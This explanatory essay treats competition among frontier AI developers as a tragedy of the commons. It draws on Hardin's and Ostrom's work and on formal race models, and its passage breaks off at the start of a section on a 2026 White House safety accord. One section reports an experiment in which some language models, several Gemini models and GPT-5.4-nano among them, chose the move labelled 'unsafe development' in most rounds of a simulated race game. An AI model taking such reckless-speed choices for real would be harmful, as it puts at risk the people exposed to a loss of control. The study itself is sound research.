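# The tragedy of the commons in AI: institutions for turning advanced AI into a shared public good

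## Commons, public goods and the ways AI could be shared

The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource by users who each act sensibly in their own interest. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968, using a pasture as his example, and later writers have applied it to fisheries, roads and the atmosphere. In artificial intelligence (AI), a similar worry concerns the few companies and states that build the most capable systems. Each may see that they are all moving dangerously fast, but also that slowing down alone would give a rival the lead and barely reduce the danger.

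People often propose to deal with this by making AI, or AI safety, a "public good" or a "commons". Economists give these terms exact meanings, and a remedy that works for one kind of good can fail for another. Licences can protect a fish stock by limiting who fishes, but they wouldn't work for a lighthouse, because ships can't be stopped from seeing its light.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two questions. Can anyone keep people from using the good? And does one person's use leave less for others?

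| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep users out | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea, groundwater, an unfenced pasture | Public good: a lighthouse, a stable climate, safety from an AI catastrophe, published model weights |
| Easy to keep users out | Private good: food, clothing, compute | Club good: a satellite network, a model that runs only on its developer's servers |

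Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. It is a private good, because a chip that one company is using is not available to another, and its owner can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also class research money and specialised staff as private goods, while the knowledge that safety research produces is close to a public good.

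Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder to classify. Copying them takes nothing from the original, so use never diminishes them, but the developer decides whether outsiders can have them. A company that keeps the weights to itself and sells access has a club good, though each answer uses some compute. De Neufville (2021) observes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that private and common interests are usually easy to align for such goods, because the provider can charge for them and the supply does not run out. If the company publishes the weights, they become a public good, and it cannot recall the copies.

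Safety from catastrophe is the clearest case in the table. If nobody loses control of a dangerous system, people in every country benefit, including those who did nothing to help. That invites free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's effort without contributing. A developer pays for its own safety work but cannot charge everyone the work protects, so Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little of it.

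The distinction between the two upper boxes matters for policy. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a fishery is open to all because nobody has closed it. Licences could close it, at least in principle, but there is no way to close off access to a true public good.

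### Hardin's pasture

*Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) recounts Hardin's example of a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin put at nearly +1. The overgrazing is a loss of −1 to the whole group, and he bears only a fraction of it. He and all the other herdsmen therefore keep adding animals.

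Suppose ten herders put a total of G animals on the pasture, and each animal earns 100 − G, because the grass thins as the herd grows. The total profit, G(100 − G), is greatest at 50 animals, which earn 50 each and 2,500 together. If every herder keeps five animals, each takes home 250.

Now suppose one herder considers adding a sixth animal. The profit per animal would drop from 50 to 49, but the herder's total profit would rise from 5 × 50 = 250 to 6 × 49 = 294, a gain of 44. The other nine herders own 45 animals, each of which would earn 1 less, so they would lose 45 and the group as a whole would lose 1. The argument depends on that loss of 45, which the herder doesn't bear. Economists call such a cost an externality.

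The herd does not stop at 51. Write g for one herder's animals. A small addition to g changes that herder's profit at the rate

100 − G − g,

since the new animal earns 100 − G and each of the g animals already there earns a little less. For the group the rate is 100 − 2G, because all G animals lose. The difference between the two, G − g, is the loss to the other nine. Each herder stops adding only when 100 − G − g reaches zero. With ten identical herders G equals 10g, so g is 100/11, or about 9. The pasture then carries about 91 animals, which earn about 826 together, a third of what was possible. No herder can do better by changing course alone, so the result is an equilibrium.

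The herders' total earnings fall as their number grows. With n herders, the total is 10,000n/(n + 1)², so together two herders earn 2,222, five earn 1,389 and a hundred earn 98. This is mildly encouraging for AI, which has few leading developers, but only if harm grows smoothly with use.

A fee of 45 per animal would bring the herd back to 50, and so would a limit of five animals each. Either way, somebody has to count the animals and enforce the rule. Hardin saw two solutions, government regulation and private ownership, and he had no faith in appeals to conscience. He was mainly writing about population growth, and he wanted governments to limit births. Frischmann and colleagues describe how economists gradually forgot that part of the essay while the phrase "tragedy of the commons" spread.

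### Open access and governed commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that shared resources need not be ruined by overuse. Hardin's pasture is a case of open access, where anyone may enter and no rule limits how much they take. Real pastures and fishing grounds often had members, rules and people who kept watch. Frischmann and colleagues say Hardin went wrong by confusing a resource with the way people run it. They use "commons" to mean an arrangement in which a community shares a resource on terms it sets itself.

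Hardin also assumed that the herders would never talk. In laboratory experiments modelled on his pasture, players who decide separately and anonymously do overharvest, much as he expected. When they can talk face to face between rounds, harvests come close to the best level for the group, although standard game theory predicts that talking should make no difference. In a later text on the Garrett Hardin Society's site, Hardin conceded that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

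Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful commons shared, and gave up, because the rules differed too much from place to place. What recurred was more general. She called these features design principles, and field studies of fisheries and other resources have since tested them:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group that may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members' costs are in proportion to their benefits.
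3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small institutions nest inside bigger ones.

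*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the list to AI. Clear boundaries mean stating which data, model weights or compute the members pool, and who the members are. Monitoring means auditing where data came from, how models behave and how much compute and energy they use. Recognition means laws that accept data trusts and cooperatives.

The translation works well for a pool of data or compute, which people join because they want to use it. It works less well for a race between rival companies. Nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt is not a developer, so rules that developers wrote among themselves would fail the third principle from the start. The fifth principle depends on a first offence doing little damage. A warning can be enough for a herder who grazes one extra cow, because the pasture can recover, but a developer's first serious violation could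 cause the accident that the rules were meant to prevent.

### Whose effort counts

Most of the communities Ostrom studied live under a state that can back up their rules. No such authority exists between states, and global public goods depend on what governments agree to do. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* therefore sorts these goods by whose effort determines the supply. Four of his types matter most here. A fifth, coordination on a common standard such as a measure of time, seldom needs enforcement.

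Some public goods depend only on the total of everyone's contributions. Barrett gives the example of climate change in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. The harm depends on total emissions, so each country would rather let others cut theirs. Blomquist and colleagues place joint work on AI safety standards in this category, but it fits only loosely because a shared standard is largely a matter of coordination. Harms that build up from many small contributions fit better, such as widespread AI-generated fraud to which each developer adds a little.

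Smallpox eradication depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate contacts, the disease might still exist. The security of dangerous models also depends on the weakest link, because thieves need only one badly guarded copy. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that every country where AI is developed or deployed needs basic safety and monitoring capabilities, which may mean that richer countries help pay for them.

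Deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth calls for a single best effort. According to Barrett's chapter for the task force, if the country that gains most would gain more than the whole cost, it will probably act alone if it must. If only the combined gains of all countries exceed the cost, they have to coordinate. AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the future of AI, classed the technical problem of controlling a superhuman system as a single-best-effort problem. Only one developer or researcher would need to discover a solution, but it would protect people only where developers adopted it, and adoption is again a weakest-link problem. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, which gives the discoverer a reason to keep it secret.

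Avoiding an AI race falls under Barrett's fourth type of public good, mutual restraint, where the good is countries not doing something. His examples include not using nuclear weapons and banning tests of them. Restraint needs no shared budget, but it is hard to enforce. Blomquist and colleagues apply only the other three types to AI safety, although this one describes the race most closely. AI Impacts did apply it, arguing that states will fear a rival that might keep the benefits of superhuman AI for itself, that this fear could start a race, and that a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons might hold them back. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because everybody knows what the nuclear taboo forbids and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while no line that clear separates a reckless pace of AI development from a careful one.

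What it takes to prevent a race then depends on whether a developer would want to hold back if all its rivals did. Barrett notes that with disease eradication, each country gains by doing its part as long as the others do theirs. If the same is true of AI developers, reliable inspection might be enough. If a developer would still prefer to race ahead while the others waited, it has to expect a penalty for doing so. Formal models of AI races differ on which of these cases is right.

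The term can also be stretched too far. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, objects that Barrett counts human rights and bans on genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argues that the concept is useful for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial, whatever their morals. Avoiding human extinction comes very close to passing that test. Slower AI development passes it less clearly, because a patient waiting for a treatment loses from the delay, and Blomquist and colleagues report that poorer countries may see safety requirements as slowing their own development.

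### What the pasture is in AI

A tragedy of the commons requires a shared resource that overuse can deplete. Training language models on human writing, the most obvious candidate in AI, does not use the writing up. Garrido-Merchán, building on work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, answers that hosting, curating and documenting data take labour and capacity that do run short. That is true, but it makes only the upkeep a common-pool resource, and the text itself remains a public good. The supply of new writing could also shrink if people who get their answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites that writers depend on for income. The problem would then be underproduction, and limiting use would be the wrong way to address it.

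Public trust in AI is more like the grass on a common pasture. One company's accident can reduce trust in every company, no company can protect its own share, and trust recovers slowly. But this shared resource mainly benefits the industry. The public does not lose when it stops trusting products that never deserved trust, and companies could protect their shared reputation by hiding accidents, which would make everyone else less safe.

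That leaves the amount of risk the world will accept. Suppose people would accept only a small total chance of catastrophe. Every developer that hurries uses up part of that allowance, leaving less for others, and keeps the profit. This is the closest match to Hardin's herders. It also explains why writers on AI safety describe the same problem in terms of both commons and public goods. The atmosphere is similar because a stable climate is a public good, while the air's limited capacity to absorb carbon is a common-pool resource.

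The analogy with a shared pasture has limits. Nobody has agreed on how much risk to allow, and nobody can count units of risk as a herder counts cows. Overgrazing thins the grass long before the pasture dies, whereas a developer may take large risks for years and see no sign of them. The herder also bears only a small part of the damage, while the head of an AI company would die in an extinction like everyone else. Fear for their own lives therefore restrains developers to some degree, but their private calculation leaves out the lives of everyone else.

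### Access, revenue and control

People who want AI to be a public good may be asking for any of three things. The first is shared access, which means that anyone can use the models, or download and change them. Published weights provide this, and Garrido-Merchán also counts publicly funded computing programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC. Of the three, access comes closest to what economists mean by a public good.

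Shared revenue means that people outside AI companies receive money from AI through taxes, dividends or public shareholdings. Money is a private good, since a dollar paid to one household cannot go to another, so sharing revenue is a question of distribution. Shared control gives the people AI affects a say in what developers build, how fast and under what safety conditions. Garrido-Merchán argues that this say distinguishes a commons from a company, where the owners decide, and from a system where a regulator imposes the rules.

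Access, income and control can each be shared without the others. A company that publishes its model's weights gives the world access, but no share of its profits and no vote on its next model. A state fund that holds non-voting shares brings in revenue but gives the public no access or control. A treaty that limits the training of new models lets governments share control, but gives citizens neither access nor income. The aims can also conflict. No one can control weights once they are published, and people who live partly on AI dividends have a reason to resist a slowdown.

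The pasture shows that they affect overuse differently. Wider access lets in more herders. Shared revenue can leave the size of the herd unchanged. If the village takes half of every herder's profit for the poor, each herder keeps half of g(100 − G), and the number of animals that maximises his profit is the same as before. The pasture still carries 91 animals, and the poor receive 413 instead of the 1,250 they would get from a well-run pasture. But if the herders pool their profits and divide them equally, each receives a tenth of G(100 − G) and wants the herd to stop at 50, the number a binding limit would set.

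The pool has to include everyone, though. If nine herders act as one and the tenth stays out, each side ends up with about 33 animals. The nine earn 123 each and the outsider earns 1,111, more than four times what the outsider would have earned if all ten had joined. An AI project that pooled the work of all but one leading developer would leave that developer in a similar position, unless the members could withhold something it needed.

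## Why competing AI labs race: models and experiments

Herders overgraze a common pasture because each bears only part of the damage. AI developers also bear only part of the danger they create, and they have a further reason to hurry because whoever finishes first may win most of the market. These two incentives need different remedies. Charging developers for the danger they create would not remove the reward for finishing first, and if they shared that reward, each would still bear only part of the danger.

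In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of the race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain time by skimping on safety. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can enmity between them. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same pressure as a collective action problem, in which competition may push companies to invest too little in safety even if all of them would prefer a safer industry. Several models from 2026 also measure how much faster developers move than they would if they could decide together.

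### Speed and danger in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, through a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research, which makes models stronger. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

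A lab at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and finishes in 18 months. Cutting that share delays it less than one might expect. In Gan's calibration total compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute for research doubles the pace. A lab that spends a share x on research arrives after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If the lab halves its research share to 0.25, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83. The right-hand side is then 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. The lab arrives only four months later, because its stock of chips keeps growing and it reaches each later stage with more compute. To arrive a year later, it would have to cut its research share to 0.077.

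In the model, a catastrophe is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, and the hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophes occur. Running a powerful AI model is dangerous for as long as it continues, and so is each step of training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety research lowers both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Waiting therefore exposes the world to each generation of AI models for more months, but more safety knowledge is available when each one arrives.

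At full speed, the monthly hazards add up to 1.39, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Slowing down enough to arrive one month later would reduce that total by about 0.083 and the probability by roughly two percentage points. Gan calls the 0.083 reduction the value of a month and quotes it as 8.3 percent.

### Why a lab refuses the extra month

If every lab delays by a month, each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same, and the group loses only a month's wait for profits, which Gan values at 0.25 percent. A common rule, which limits every lab at once, should therefore keep slowing them down until another month would save less than 0.25 percent of hazard.

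A lab deciding alone bears the whole loss from its own delay but counts only a third of the benefit, because the other two labs also benefit from the danger it avoids. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile to that lab only if it reduces the hazard by three times as much, 0.75 percent. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one lab's speed that falls on the others.

Arriving late also hurts a lab's chances in the contest for the prize. Gan supposes that the prize makes up half of everything the labs have at stake, and that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 percent of the time instead of a third. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a contest sensitivity κ, the hazard that a month must save is

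N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent.

That is 33 times the figure for a common rule, and it explains why the labs stop at the speed they do. The table compares the race with cases where one or both of the forces behind it are absent. The 37 months in the second row follow from the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Situation | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
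|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each bears all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins, but each bears a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

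The share of the gap that the contest explains depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 of the 69 points between the race and the common rule, or 91 percent. If each lab first has to bear all the hazard it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders.

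The shares differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. If it counted all the danger, the prize would give it much less reason to speed up. Either remedy alone would therefore reduce the danger a great deal, and the 91 percent doesn't measure how much danger commercial rivalry "causes".

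The common rule in the table is close to a halt. Labs following it would spend about eighty times as much compute on safety as on capabilities for nearly six years. A government seems more likely to try the version with a one-year limit, which leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### What Gan assumed

All of these inputs are judgments or assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to motivate labs, given the other assumptions, to explain why they race this fast towards this much danger, but it can't prove that they race for the prize.

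The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, but the contest's share of the gap falls to 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails because impatience and the hazard externality push labs past the assumed speed without any contest. It also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because exposure then matters so much that no strength of contest makes 50 percent research the best choice. If the contest instead keeps its original strength, labs race harder, at the model's upper limit of 95 percent.

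Labs in Gan's model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so if every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. Real labs need paying customers and would probably not go that far, but when safety work makes speed less dangerous, they could plausibly use part of the improvement to go faster.

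### One careful lab, and too many labs

A single lab that slows to the level of the common rule achieves about a quarter of what the rule would. In Gan's calculation, its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. Otherwise they speed up. A promise by all three labs to keep to the slow pace would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

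The number of labs matters as much as their intentions. Two racing labs would take almost 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that adding a lab adds no danger if the pace stays the same. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

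Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, firms divide a fixed industry-wide pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

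The same cutoff determines whether limiting compute helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded race it also makes AGI more dangerous, but when there are few firms, the extra resources can go to safety as well as speed, so a cap on compute could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project that enters the race, can sometimes help. They are also more hopeful than Gan about a single firm that credibly commits to caution, and expect its rivals to slow down in response.

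### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, labs would move at the pace a common rule would set, even without one, if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. They would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would disappear too. In an ordinary race, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the danger it adds. With a shared frontier, each lab does a third of the total research, so it contributes a third of the time saved and a third of the danger, and it weighs the two as a common rule would. Research costs nothing extra in the model. If labs had to pay for it, each would have a reason to free-ride on the others' discoveries, and progress would be even slower.

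Gan calls this open source, but real open releases fall well short of it. A delay of a few months before publication gives a lab a head start, which brings back part of the race. Labs also keep some research to themselves. A company that publishes a model's weights may say little about how it trained the model, which rivals need to know to keep up. Foreign competitors would also read the findings, but they are not part of Gan's model. The only danger included in his model is loss of control, not what criminals or terrorists might do with published methods. The result is useful mainly because it shows that openness reduces racing only if it stops labs from keeping a lead, which publishing last year's model doesn't do.

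### When rivals can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps to it. Labs can't slow down on condition that the others do, or punish a lab that breaks a promise, which is partly why promises fail in the model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Their model also includes a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle, which rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms can go. There is no risk while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk grows with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

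The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to advance faster than safety. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it advances at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and suppose safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5. When the hazard, averaged in a suitable way over the race, is below the 0.5 difference between these rates, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to keep pace with safety can last.

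If the hazard is above 1, racing is not an equilibrium. A firm that slows from full speed to the pace of safety gives up 1 in profit growth, and avoiding the danger is worth more than that even if its rival never slows down. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms racing and both slowing down are equilibria, because each firm does best by matching its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in this middle range, with a hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers pacing until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe and better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. Those two payoffs differ only slightly, so whether the industry is safe or reckless depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. The firms need a reason to believe each other rather than an outside penalty, and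 the threat of going back to a race can sustain their agreement.

This depends on two conditions. First, the firms must not already be too far beyond the safety threshold. If they are, a leader would give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing, even against a rival willing to pace. An agreement is therefore easier to start early. Second, the firms must see each other's progress soon enough. A company's best model may exist for months before outsiders learn of it, and during that time the company can break the agreement unnoticed. In the example above, six months of secret racing would build a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay between development and disclosure stays below a certain length.

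This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information makes a race more dangerous. But in that model each team makes a single decision, so it can't use what it learns about the others to respond to them later. In the newer model a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that a speed-up is noticed sooner. This is easier to arrange than a treaty, but it helps only if the companies would want to pace themselves if they could trust each other.

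### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Higher danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion. Two countries are each close to deploying AGI. The leader gets the prize V if the system turns out safe, which has probability π, and pays a development cost I. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. With the whole prize going to the winner, the payoffs are

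leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, development costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100 and the prize is worth 30. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower's is −20. Each country would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A prize above 12.5 is enough to start the race, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 200 widens the region, because the upper limit rises to 62.5 while the lower limit stays the same.

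The race gets worse when a developer believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, going first reduces the country's expected loss by 10. That equals its development cost, so it would deploy even if there were no prize for winning. Its incentive to go first also grows with how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

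Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more terrible war makes a first strike less attractive. The contrast depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so a country that waits suffers as much as one that doesn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses makes the world safer, at least for a while, so the size of the danger matters. Tan accepts that timing matters, because the model describes a race already under way. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who in 2025 modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

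If Tan's assumption does hold, warnings about extinction won't slow anyone down, and the remedy has to change the payoffs. One option is to make the leader deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make the leader as cautious as the two countries would be if they acted together. Nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other option is to share the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would have the same effect as the full deposit, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first.

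### People and language models in a race game

These models assume that players calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned it more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both players split the points if they tied.

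Each unsafe move raised the risk that the winner would lose everything it had earned. The risk reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who chose unsafe development every time. In a nine-round game at the 60 percent level, two players who always choose safety tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize with a risk of under 7 percent and can expect about 103 points, while the other gets 8.6. If both choose unsafe development throughout, each can expect only 27.

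Data from 338 participants supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their risk preferences, measured separately, did not predict their choices. The 10 percent group was added later. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

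The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, and those who were behind chose it more, but the result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. This estimate was for pairs who had both just played safe. For a player who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules may also explain some of the effect. Only winners and players who tied could lose their earnings, so a player who expected to finish behind risked no earnings by playing unsafe. A company that falls behind in AI, however, would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. Because the experiment included no shared danger, it is evidence about rivalry but not about the commons.

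Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people did almost everything that any of the models did.

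In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, making unsafe choices 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When prompted to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it made unsafe choices more often in the lead than in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development more than 80 percent of the time regardless of its position. Adding players had no consistent effect.

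Some models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues tested one small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Larger models may understand the game far better, but a model that avoids a move labelled "unsafe" may still be reacting to the label. The results give little reason to expect that AI agents would all approach such a race the same way if companies let them make the decisions. Their choices would depend heavily on which model a company used and how it worded the instructions.

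### Is the present pace too fast?

All of this matters only if developers, or the public, would be better off going more slowly, and there is a serious case that they wouldn't. The people who run AI companies share the danger and would own a large part of the gains from success, so they already have strong reasons to avoid a reckless pace. Delay would also postpone cures for diseases. Some political pressures slow AI down too, because a politician who restricts chip exports or passes a strict AI law gets credit at home, while slower progress hurts the whole world. If the pressures to speed up and slow down roughly cancel out, each developer's best pace is close to everyone's best pace, and there is no tragedy of the commons.

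This view can be tested. Companies that wanted everyone to slow down, but couldn't risk doing so alone, would lobby for limits on the whole industry while racing as hard as they could. For years there was little sign of such lobbying. But in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development and, as Fudenberg and Koh note, other leaders of American AI companies soon backed the idea. This is only moderate evidence against the view, because companies give up little by supporting a rule in public, and critics suspect that the established companies want protection from newcomers.

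Shared danger does not necessarily stop labs from racing. In Gan's model, the labs race even though a catastrophe would wipe out every lab's entire stake. A lab's incentive to slow down depends on how much danger it can remove by slowing down alone, which may be very little even if it stands to lose everything.

The argument about the cost of delay is stronger, but its force depends on the size of the risk. In Gan's model, the benefit of a month's delay at racing speed is proportional to the total hazard. If full speed carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's delay reduces that chance by 0.31 percentage points, just above the 0.25 points at which the labs would together stop slowing down. By the same proportion, they would have no joint reason to slow down if the chance were about 4 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those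 researchers were not estimating the danger of a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher, but the low end of their range is close to the 4 percent threshold.

That threshold is based only on what the labs stand to lose, and it should be lower for the public. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.06 percent of the world's population every month. Even on the generous assumption that finished AI would prevent all these deaths, a month of delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. On Gan's proportions, a month of delay would lower it by that much even if the risk at full speed were only a little over 1 percent.

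Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. Anyone who thinks the risk is well below 1 percent can reasonably reject this argument. The online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders, which is fair because nobody knows the true number.

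The case for slowing down depends just as much on a second unknown, whether waiting makes AI safer. If safety research made no progress during a delay, an extra month would only prolong the exposure, and in Gan's model neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. To estimate how much safety research helps, Gan uses another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that government limits on each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause would achieve the same reduction. If it would achieve much less, the case for slowing down is weaker, however dangerous AI may be.

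## Voluntary restraint: the 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump. Some of these leaders had supported a slowdown that same month, but the accord does not limit how fast any company may develop AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can restrain themselves without government help if racing is dangerous enough and each can see what the others are doing. The accord is an early indication of what the leading companies will promise when nobody can force them.

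### From an open letter to the White House

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, became the best-known advocate of slowing down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. Four years earlier, models could barely write a sensible line of code, and by 2026 they wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies.

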